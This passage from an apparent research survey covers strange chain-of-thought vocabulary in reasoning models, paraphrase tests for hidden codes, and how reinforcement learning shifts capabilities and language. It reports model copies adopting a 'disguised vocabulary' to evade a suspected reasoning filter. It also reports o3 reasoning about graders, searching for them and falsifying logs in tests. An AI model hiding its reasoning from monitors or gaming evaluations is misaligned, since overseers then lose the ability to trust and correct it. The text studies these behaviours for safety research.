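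Jose and nostalgebraist still disagreed about whether Targon's garbled reasoning helped. Jose pointed out that garbled reasoning could be worse than clear reasoning but better than none, so Novita's higher accuracy doesn't prove that Targon's text was useless. nostalgebraist accepted this point but suspected that the text was useless anyway, without having tested it. Jose also thinks his Qwen results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of that. DeepSeek also reported R1-Zero's poor readability, so the evidence for it doesn't depend only on Jose's experiment.

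### Why deleting text proves little

Even with a perfect server, a fall in accuracy after a cut wouldn't show that the odd words carry meaning. Cutting a chain of thought where it becomes illegible also removes everything after that point, including any clear reasoning. Cutting an ordinary chain of thought at the same point would lower accuracy too. Harder questions also produce more illegible text, so the cuts mostly affect questions that need a lot of reasoning.

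Ordinary text is sensitive to deletions as well. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) describes training a model on mathematical reasoning with random words missing. Removing 5 percent of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and removing 20 percent lowered it much more. This happened with both Claude's original reasoning and a paraphrase of it, so the loss isn't evidence of a secret code.

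Small changes to a model's habits can also make it perform worse. When Roger asked a model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without rewording anything, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell by 7 percent. A model that has learned to write "marinade" might do worse without the word even if it doesn't help the model reason, much as a tennis player might serve worse if forbidden to bounce the ball first.

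A passage could also be filler that helps only by giving the network room to calculate. Deleting it would then lower accuracy even though its words mean nothing. Roger tested a crude version of this by training a model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It did poorly, as did a model trained to answer without reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore valuable in mathematics for some reason other than room to calculate, though that room could still help a little in other tasks.

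### o3 and its own vocabulary

These doubts about R1 don't extend to o3. OpenAI ran the model itself, and the odd words turned up regularly, more often on GPQA questions than in tests of scheming. This is some evidence against the idea that o3 uses them to conceal misbehaviour. But outsiders can't edit o3's raw reasoning, and the downloadable GPT-OSS-120B doesn't use the same odd words, so they have only been able to test the words by putting them in prompts.

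In one informal test, a user asked o3 to invent a sudoku puzzle and scattered "disclaim", "marinade", "illusions", "vantage" and "overshadow" through the request. The visible reasoning didn't mention them. When the user substituted other out-of-place words, such as "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer", o3's output included comments on them and a guess that they were a stylistic choice. The user tentatively suggested that the odd words o3 often uses are padding that shifts its activations in some simple direction.

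The result is intriguing, but the evidence for it is weak. When another user tried the same "glitch" prompt, o3's only related comment was about wanting "a more glitchy feel". A glitch-themed sudoku is also easier to imagine than a disclaim-themed one. When this user tried near-synonyms of the odd words, including "renounce", "sauce" and "visions", o3 misread them as a request to leave out references. OpenAI shows users only a summary of o3's reasoning, so the summary may have left out signs that o3 noticed the words. A proper test would need many different prompts, each repeated many times.

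The second user also showed o3 five of its words and asked what special meanings they might have, but got no useful answer. The words could still have meanings that o3 can't explain, just as native English speakers use "the" correctly but struggle to define it. OpenAI's training also shaped how o3 uses these words while reasoning, but OpenAI had no particular reason to teach it to recognise them in a user's message.

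The published transcripts are better evidence, and they suggest that the strange words have different roles. In one, o3 writes that a developer's rule "overshadows user instruction", where a person would write "overrides". The verb is correctly inflected and its meaning is clear. By contrast, one reader counted 114 appearances of "marinade", and 100 of them were in the fixed phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". A word that nearly always appears in the same phrase adds very little information, so it is a poor candidate for part of an efficient language. Elsewhere o3 repeats a 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on.

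According to researchers who compared versions of o3, these repetitive loops seem to have become common only with the safety training that followed capabilities training, and that safety training included supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning itself. The earlier version repeated itself much less, but words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" had already changed meaning. Most people in the debate agree that the loops do nothing, but they disagree about the rest of the odd text.

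Part of that disagreement comes from confusing whether a strange word means something with whether it helps the model reason. "Watchers" plainly means something in o3's reasoning, but that doesn't show it works any better than "graders" would. More capable models reason in more ordinary English, which suggests a model can do without the strange words, even if developers trained them away.

### Shorthand, and a very bad game of cards

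It is easier to see where compressed language comes from in DeepSeek V3.2, because anyone can read its reasoning. On logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model begins in nearly complete sentences. As the reasoning gets longer, it drops verbs, leaves out spaces after commas and abbreviates the animal names. DeepSeek penalised the model for length in training, so these changes could look like the start of a more economical language.

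The abbreviations often save no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, but only 89 with the words written out in full. The model is probably imitating people, who abbreviate to save letters, rather than inventing an efficient code, which would save tokens.

Some of the Chinese that appears in English reasoning suggests the same thing. In one case a model wrote 也不知到, a misspelling of 也不知道, "also don't know". The last characters of the two phrases are both pronounced dào, and people who type Chinese by its pronunciation easily pick the wrong one. The model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the mistake from text that people typed.

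Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model's reasoning became illegible in a few reinforcement learning environments when it ran for a long time. In the worst of these, a card puzzle, Mythos 5 would start in understandable language near the end of training and gradually slide into invented jargon, strings of hyphens, arrows and skull emojis. It typically returned to normal language just before using a tool or replying to a person.

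Anthropic prints an extreme sample in which some of the notation can be worked out. The puzzle seems to be a kind of solitaire in which the player can park cards in spare cells. The model writes "{6♠}+2", then "{6♠ 9♥}+1", and then marks a set of three cards "FULL". That fits a game with three cells, where the number after the plus sign is how many cells are still free. Every set marked "FULL" in the sample contains exactly three cards. Skull symbols appear where a sequence of moves hits a dead end.

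So at least part of this nearly illegible passage records the state of the game, and deleting that part would presumably make the model lose track. The passage also contains a long scream ("AAAAAAAAAAAARGH") and the German curse "verdammt", which record nothing about the game. A frustrated person's notes might look much the same, apart from the hyphen between nearly every pair of words. Those hyphens probably don't save any tokens, and may be a habit that training never discouraged.

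### Tests for a hidden code

A model could encode an intermediate result in something as subtle as the choice of a bulleted list over a numbered one. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes such encoded reasoning from post-hoc rationalization, in which the model writes a plausible derivation for an answer it has already settled on. Rewording the text should worsen the performance of a model that relies on a code, but should not affect a model whose text had no influence on its answer.

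Roger tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He took 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of the model and had an older Claude model paraphrase them. He then fine-tuned one copy of 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. Retraining avoids the disruption caused by editing a model's reasoning as it works, because each copy learns to write in the style it has to use. The two copies did about equally well on a standard mathematics benchmark, so the exact wording seems to have mattered little.

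The paraphrases could have preserved some of a code. If they destroyed only a fifth of it, its true contribution might be five times the small gap between the two copies, or roughly 7 percentage points. A code might also help a model learn during reinforcement learning even though a later copy can manage without it.

In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes using 9,000 mathematics transcripts, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser. The two copies again performed very similarly. The transcripts came from an earlier checkpoint, but it had already been through most of its reinforcement learning, and Anthropic expects that any encoding would have developed gradually.

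This is good evidence that Mythos Preview doesn't rely on a hidden code for mathematics. The test could easily miss a code that a model uses only occasionally, such as when it has something to hide, because that would barely affect its average score on mathematics problems. Anthropic also cautions that although the model probably doesn't encode its reasoning, it may not always write down what a monitor needs to know.

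Anthropic found one incident of deliberate disguise while monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5. Several copies of the model had accidentally been set to work in the same directory and were shutting down one another's processes. Some copies wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and decided to adopt what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic could still work out what the copies were doing and why.

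### The best explanation for each model

The evidence suggests that R1's strange words came from a breakdown caused by the host. R1-Zero's switching between English and Chinese is harder to classify. When DeepSeek later rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, performance dropped slightly. The switching may have helped a little, or the additional reward may have interfered with the main one.

Shorthand best explains the compressed reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2 and, for the most part, Mythos 5. It records results that the models later use, but the same notes in plain language should work just as well.

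No single explanation covers all the odd words in o3's reasoning, or in the published reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which resembles o3's and shares words such as "illusions". In o3's reasoning, "watchers" and "overshadows" are meaningful words whose senses have drifted, while "marinade" and the loops look more like leftovers or breakdown. Nobody has publicly shown that any of this vocabulary outperforms English, or that any of the words acts as a trigger. OpenAI could test this by taking o3's raw reasoning, replacing the odd passages with plain paraphrases, random words or dots of the same length, and letting the model continue from each version.

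## How far does reinforcement learning move a model from its training data?

Researchers measure this distance mainly by comparing the problems a model can solve before and after reinforcement learning, or by comparing the probabilities the two versions give to the same text, usually with the KL divergence. On both measures, most published training runs leave a model fairly close to where it started. But a model can move a short distance and still behave very differently, as OpenAI's o3 illustrates.

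### The case for sharpening

The usual test of what a model can solve is pass@k, the share of problems it gets right at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 is closer to measuring what the model can solve at all, given plenty of time and someone to check its answers. If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, making solutions it could already produce more likely, pass@1 should rise and pass@256 should barely change.

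Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the originals overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and kept another 821 for testing:

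| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had seen every training problem about 29 times. After step 150, its accuracy rose by another 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on the unseen ones. Some of the later loss at 256 attempts may therefore come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems, and a larger set might have reduced it.

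The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, a Qwen base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model might have solved some by lucky guessing, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest ones it had solved. They found at least one valid chain of thought for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is much less plausible because a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

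They then checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that it gave them high probability, similar to that of its own most typical solutions. This check covered only two problems and averaged over all the tokens in a solution. A few odd words among a thousand ordinary ones would hardly affect the average, so the result is weak evidence about language drift.

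Several smaller studies agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, although longer training modestly improved reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in recalling facts, with the trained models' lead shrinking as the number of attempts approaches 256. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report on Qwen3-14B, concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. Its evidence is a single run in which pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which would be a difference of one problem on a 30-question test.

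### The case for new strategies

Liu and colleagues took the opposite position in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that a model can find solutions its base model doesn't if reinforcement learning is prolonged enough and the tasks are new to it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a compromise, that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's performance where its base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the base model can do.

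If so, popular mathematics benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model has learned new strategies. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) points out that many small base models already solve nearly all the problems in these benchmarks within 1,024 attempts, which leaves almost no room for improvement. It offers 181 harder problems, each of which at least one such model failed to solve in that many attempts. Every model tested failed to solve 41 of them.

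Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found support for both positions in one experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. On mathematics, they mostly saw the pattern Yue and colleagues described. On BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solves, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent.

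Sharpening alone could produce the BoxNet result, even though it looks like a new ability. Suppose the base model solves a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 is about 10 percent. If training makes the same solution ten times as likely, pass@1024 rises to 64 percent, although the model has learned nothing new. No finite number of attempts can fully distinguish a new solution from one that was extremely rare before training.

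Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to sort the solutions by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's solutions followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming task, the base model always compared positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's 16 solutions used binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range. The base model had used binary search on a different question, so the technique wasn't new. Sixteen attempts is also a small sample, and a strategy that the base model uses 2 percent of the time would have a 72 percent chance of not appearing in it.

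*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on what happens when a model lacks a strategy. Researchers fine-tuned three groups of models to solve artificial problems by reasoning forwards, backwards, or in either direction at random. Reinforcement learning then taught the third group to pick the better direction for each problem and made its backward reasoning much more accurate. The models that knew only one direction levelled off at about 50 or 60 percent on longer problems and never developed the other direction.

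### Search agents

The best evidence for new abilities comes from agents, which act over many steps and see the results. For *KARL* (2026), researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model than any that Yue and colleagues tested, to search collections of documents. After three rounds of training on one task, its best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen. On another task, the original model had failed some questions sixteen times, and the trained model solved 37.2 percent of them at least once. The researchers had removed those questions from the training data, so the model must have used something it learned elsewhere.

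However, sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model couldn't answer a question. In many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, the trained model would still have been ahead at k = 16, and the original overtook it only with more attempts. The *KARL* results show that training on some questions can make other, harder ones much easier, but not that the original model would have failed those given several hundred attempts.

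*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) allowed models 64 attempts at each question. The hardest questions need two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. Reinforcement learning raised the number of these that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve from 77 to 81 out of 100, with five gained and one lost. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of a new ability. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions lowered the number to 73. The difference between the two methods is more convincing, because the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned one couldn't, and the reverse was true of only one.

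### Testing the crossover, and ProRL's own model

The sharpening case rests mostly on graphs in which the base model's curve crosses the trained model's. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested whether these crossings were statistically significant. Of nine public models tested under the usual limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one clearly led its base model early and clearly trailed it later. Even that result disappeared after a correction for testing several models at once.

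The length limits matter because an answer that is cut off counts as wrong, and base models tend to ramble. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit on 31 percent of its attempts and its trained version on 12 percent. The curves crossed with a limit of 32,000 tokens but not with 8,000.

Yang then ran a cleaner comparison, with the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model had a pass@1 of 72 percent, against 60 percent for the model it was trained from. But it fell behind that model somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts, and at 128 it trailed by 2.1 points. A second model of that size also fell behind, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

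This is evidence against any claim that prolonged training expands what a model can do on every kind of task. It doesn't contradict ProRL's main claim, which concerns unfamiliar tasks that the base model usually fails, because this model was already good at competition mathematics before the prolonged training.

Training affected individual problems very differently. The starting model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Across the models Yang examined, training made most of the hardest problems easier, often several times easier. The losses came from the 2 or 3 percent of solvable problems on which a trained model had settled on a single wrong answer. Giving the model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from usually didn't help. Training had evidently made the model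 commit to a line of reasoning, which was wrong on a few problems.

### RL's Razor

Unlike pass@k, which measures only whether an answer is right, KL divergence depends on the whole text. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used it in *RL's Razor* to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested them on unrelated skills. The reinforcement learning used a right-or-wrong reward with no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the copies trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old skills, while the fine-tuned ones lost many.

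The best predictor of this forgetting was KL(base ‖ trained), measured on the new task. It explained 96 percent of the variation in how much networks forgot in a toy experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, and 71 percent in the language models. The size of the change in a network's weights was a much worse predictor.

Reinforcement learning might keep a model close to its starting point for two reasons. It trains the model on its own outputs, and it makes wrong answers less likely as well as right ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these effects by comparing four training methods. The two that used the model's own outputs moved it less, whether or not they penalised wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that the model sometimes writes, whereas fine-tuning on a dataset can train it on text that it would almost never have written. The name "RL's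 Razor" refers to reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions that stay close to the original model.

Supervised fine-tuning can also keep a model close to its base version. In the toy experiment, the researchers identified the correct labels closest to what the base network already tended to output. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

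*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning lowered them by almost nothing. But reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve a model's other abilities. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, each got worse at some other tasks, and those tasks often differed between models. Shenfeld and colleagues also caution that nobody knows whether their result holds for the largest models.

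The razor gives some reason to expect models to keep their ordinary wording, because a solution in familiar English is normally closer to the base model than the same solution in a private vocabulary. But this is only a tendency, as words like o3's "marinade" show, and it may be weaker on unfamiliar tasks.

### The price of a rare solution

The theory behind *RL's Razor* also gives the smallest KL divergence from the base model that a model can have if it is always right. If the base model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the closest such model gives only the correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model. Each correct answer is then 1/p times as likely as before. KL(trained ‖ base) is the average logarithm of that ratio, so it equals ln(1/p). Any other model that is always right would also change the proportions among the correct answers, which would increase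 the divergence.

| Base success rate, p | Smallest divergence, ln(1/p) | Base model's pass@256 | Chance of any success in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.9 nats | 99.4% | 27.6% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 nats | 0.03% | 0.0016% |

Reaching perfect accuracy would count as pure sharpening on the first problem, because the base model almost always solves it within 256 attempts, but would look like a new ability on the last. Yet it would move the model only 9.9 nats further on the last problem than on the first. At DeepSeek's penalty of 0.001 per nat, the full 13.8 nats for the last problem would reduce the reward by less than 0.014 points, while a correct answer earns 1 point.

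The obstacle to solving such problems with reinforcement learning is therefore finding a first success to reinforce, not the distance the model has to move. At p = 0.02, the model needs 50 attempts on average, and at p = 0.000001 it needs a million. Until it succeeds, every answer in the group is wrong and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to widen the range of problems a model can solve. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 of their five models by 0.5 points. In each of three rounds, they then trained each model on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, and followed this with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. Yue and colleagues had likewise found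 that training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning widened what it could solve. In both cases the new material came from a teacher, which fits the view that reinforcement learning is better at strengthening a strategy than at discovering one.

A model can sometimes learn to find a very rare solution without a teacher, because the individual steps may not be rare. If a problem takes six decisions in a row, and the base model gets each one right one time in ten, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. Easier problems might need only one or two of those decisions, so the model can learn them there. If it learns to make each decision correctly nine times in ten, it will solve the hard problem 53 percent of the time, even if it has never received a reward on that problem.

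Something like this could explain how the *KARL* model came to answer questions that its developers had left out of training. Much of the dispute depends on whether researchers care about individual steps, in which case they could fairly call it sharpening, or about finished solutions, in which case they could call it a new strategy. It is still unclear how far such combinations can go with much more training. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps and Yue and colleagues for 450, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400.

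### Reasoning about the grader

Changes in what a model can solve are easier to measure than changes in what it pays attention to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) provides the clearest public evidence of the second kind of change. The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. A model is metagaming when it reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. It needn't decide whether it is in a test, and it may be wrong about what earns a reward.

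During o3's capabilities training, the model increasingly recognised when its alignment was being tested, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. The share of alignment-test transcripts showing this recognition rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of task.

In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Over the same period, the model didn't get significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones when asked directly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that its inclination to bring up testing changed more than its ability to recognise a test.

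That inclination also depended on the stakes. One quiz came with a warning that a high score would block the model's deployment. Over training, the model remarked more often that it was in an evaluation. When the researchers changed the warning so that a low score would block deployment, these remarks did not increase. If the remarks were a verbal habit that had spread everywhere, they should have increased in both versions.

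The model's misconduct did not always increase as it talked more about graders. It sometimes searched its working environment for a grader it assumed was there. But in a survey where it could give false answers to a safety board, its rate of misaligned actions ended about where it began, and it rarely managed to cheat in training.

OpenAI's later training had mixed effects. Between the end of the capabilities period and the released o3, metagaming on an impossible programming task fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. On the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In the log scenario, metagaming dropped from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. These drops may mean that the model had learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it had stopped writing this part of its reasoning down. The researchers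 can't yet tell which. Confirmed cases were rare in real conversations, at about 0.01 percent of a sample of OpenAI's internal programming sessions and 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT.

### Familiar ingredients, different conduct

Metagaming could easily have originated in pretraining. People often write about what examiners want, how hidden tests work and whether their boss is watching, and AI researchers publish descriptions of their own evaluations. The model already recognised 2 percent of the alignment tests at the first checkpoint, and its ability to identify tests barely changed after that. This suggests that reinforcement learning made an existing kind of reasoning more common. But it also changed when the model reasons this way and gave words like "watchers" new senses, so the model isn't simply repeating human text.

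The forum essay *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that reinforcement learning adds little to what a model knows. A few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model, so nearly all of its knowledge still comes from pretraining. The author therefore expects its reasoning to stay close to human reasoning, which he or she considers mostly benign. In the comments, a researcher who had worked on o3's transcripts objected that o3 speculates at length about its reward and that its reasoning became harder to read as training went on. The author replied that the tests in question practically prompt such thoughts, and that an older model monitoring the reasoning would still catch clear sabotage.

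The author is probably right that most of the material is human, but that isn't clearly reassuring, because human text also includes plenty of people who behave well only when someone is watching. The small amount of information that reinforcement learning adds doesn't limit what a model might do either. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain takes about 20 bits, and a megabyte is 8 million bits. The essay's stronger argument is that current models can't easily guess how they will be graded, so reasoning about the grader gains them little. Its author therefore doubts that the few kilobytes it takes to make a model try hard would also push it towards scheming.

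The same arithmetic applies to o3. A rise from 2 to 20.6 percent in how often a model mentions something requires a divergence of only 0.31 nats per transcript from the earlier checkpoint. Writing "lantern" instead of "therefore" half the time at a single point in a text would require five times as much. OpenAI hasn't published o3's actual divergence, which was presumably far larger because so much else about its writing changed. But even with that figure, one couldn't tell from the total how much of it came from metagaming.

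KL divergence can hide a change in behaviour in two further ways. First, it is usually averaged over many prompts. If a one-in-a-million behaviour became certain on one prompt in 10,000 and nothing else changed, the average would rise by about 0.0014 nats. Second, KL(base ‖ trained), the direction that best predicts forgetting, depends very little on how rare a behaviour was before training. Making a behaviour 99 percent likely requires a divergence of at least 4.4 nats if the base model showed it 2 percent of the time, and 4.6 nats if it showed it once in a million.

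Large divergences can be just as misleading. A model that wrote "lantern" for "therefore" a hundred times in one chain of thought could be as much as 460 nats from its base model and otherwise behave exactly as before.

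## When does reinforcement learning change the language of reasoning?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning changes a model's wording when some words appear more often in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. This may happen by chance, or because those words accompany a habit that helped. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) argues that drift arises mainly when a model trains on tasks that are new to it. The idea is plausible, but the paper's theorems prove less about wording than they seem to, and its experiment used very small models.

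### How a meaningless word gains credit

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets four answers right. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Two of the eight answers contain "lantern" where a person would write "therefore", and the word has no effect on whether an answer is right. Adding up the advantages of the answers that contain it gives the word's net credit:

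| Where the two uses of "lantern" fall | Chance | Net credit |
|---|---|---|
| Both in correct answers | 21% | +2 |
| One in a correct answer, one in a wrong one | 57% | 0 |
| Both in wrong answers | 21% | −2 |

The average credit is zero, but about one time in five, training on this question makes "lantern" more likely for no good reason.

Over many questions, the luck mostly evens out. After 10,000 questions like this one, luck alone would typically give the word a total credit of about 130, positive or negative. A word with 52 percent of its uses in correct answers would have accumulated about 800. After only 100 questions, luck would typically contribute about 13 and the real difference about 8. Luck therefore matters most early in training and for words the model rarely writes.

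If luck makes a word such as "lantern" more common, later luck doesn't tend to reverse the rise. The word now appears more often in correct and wrong answers alike, so its next change is as likely to be up as down. A harmless mutation can spread through a small population of animals in the same way. This random movement should be slow in a large training run with big batches and small steps. It is therefore a poor explanation for o3's use of "overshadow", which was up to 60,000 times as frequent as in ordinary web text, according to a comment under the forum essay *the unintelligibility is ours*.

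In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of cancelling in real training by comparing every token's probability just before and after a single GRPO update. Nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their answer's advantage, so many words in correct answers became less likely. This happens because changing a word's probability in one answer also changes it in others, mainly where the model was unsure about the same word in both. Leaving such matching tokens out of an update shifted a word's probability in the expected direction about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when random tokens were left out.

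Their formula for what survives the cancelling is a covariance. In simplified form, for a given word,

net credit = sum over answers of advantage × (uses in this answer − average uses per answer)

When training uses both correct and wrong answers, a word that is equally common in both gets no net reinforcement. In one experiment, training on correct answers alone mostly reinforced formatting and stock phrases. Including wrong answers shifted the reinforcement towards words that connect steps of reasoning. Wrong answers therefore do a lot to keep training from exaggerating a model's verbal habits.

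### Words that don't cancel

The loan experiment in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* shows that a correlation can mislead training. Andy Arditi and others varied the secret rule that determined which applications the model should approve. Training usually made the model mention the relevant fact more if doing so had correlated with correct decisions beforehand, and made it mention the fact less if doing so had correlated with wrong ones. For example, one rule approved only applicants with a negative net income. Before training, when the model mentioned income, it usually treated a high income as a good sign and made the wrong decision. Training then favoured reasoning that ignored or played down income, even though income determined the correct decision.

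Arditi also made a trained loan model answer without writing any reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 99.5 percent to 73.6 percent, or to 81.3 percent with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. The essay concludes that the reasoning was mostly a leftover and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion is too strong, because if half the applicants qualified, guessing would score 50 percent and the model would have kept only about half to two-thirds of its lead over guessing. A commenter added that a penalty on length would probably eliminate useless text, which suggests that leftovers should be most common in models trained without such a penalty.

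Hard questions make the credit more erratic, because a rare success has a large advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives this advantage as the square root of the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, or about 2.65 for one success in eight. The credit for an odd word in that success cancels only if the word also appears in all seven failures. Such large credits are rare, and smaller penalties balance them over many questions, so difficulty alone doesn't favour odd words.

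Unlikely words also get bigger updates. The update to the model's score for a word with probability p is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a word at 1 percent and 0.10 for a word at 90 percent. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that unlikely tokens therefore influence training disproportionately and hold back learning about likely ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, in which GRPO reinforces locally mistaken tokens because the answer containing them was correct.

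In *STAPO*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) attribute training instability to about 0.01 percent of tokens, or roughly one in a 10,000-token chain of thought. These are unlikely tokens that the model happened to pick when it was confident in a different one. When the researchers ignored these tokens in correct answers during training, average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were 11.5 percent higher than with rival methods, or 3.7 percent higher with less random sampling. Ignoring every unlikely token in correct answers made performance worse, because the model stopped exploring. A model needs some unusual words to find new approaches, and the algorithm can't easily identify which ones.

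Meta used a blunter method while training its Code World Model, when gibberish could increase after some garbled attempts succeeded. *CWM* (2025) describes a filter that discarded any attempt containing a token that was rare in general and had a probability below about one in 950,000 in context. This stopped the increase. The filter would not have caught o3's "watchers" or "scoreboard", because they are common words that o3 had come to produce with high probability.

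The clearest case of credit changing a model's language is a switch from one human language to another. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that when models reason in less common languages, GRPO's advantages quickly shift towards English tokens and the model soon switches to English. Harder problems can trigger the switch even in languages with a fair amount of training data. Further GRPO on models trained on R1's reasoning failed to restore the original language. But the models in these experiments moved towards the language that dominated their pretraining rather than inventing a private one.

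### Earlier agents that changed their language

Reinforcement learning produced new codes well before reasoning models existed. Sullivan and Koller describe two examples. In 2018, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained groups of simple agents that started with no language but could send one another abstract symbols. A reward for reaching goals was enough for the agents to invent a code that combined symbols into larger meanings. In 2020, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues started with small networks that had already learned some human language, and trained them to play games in which one player tells another which object it means. The players' language drifted, and some words changed meaning.

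In both cases the reward depended on another player understanding the message. The model that writes a chain of thought also reads it, so a change that would confuse a separate listener need not hurt the model's performance, as long as training changes how the model reads a word along with how it writes it. However, the agents of 2018 had no earlier language to keep, whereas a modern model starts with strong tendencies learned from an enormous amount of human text. These experiments show that a reward can create or change a language, but they provide little evidence about how strongly pretraining limits such changes.

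### Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift

To prove anything about drift, Sullivan and Koller first need a measure of it. Write x for a prompt, z for the chain of thought and y for the final answer. They assume a fixed distribution P of what people would write in response to each prompt, which nobody can actually compute. The language drift of a model π is then

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

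With P as its first argument, the measure resembles the one that best predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*, so Sullivan and Koller describe drift as the degree to which a model has forgotten how to write like a person.

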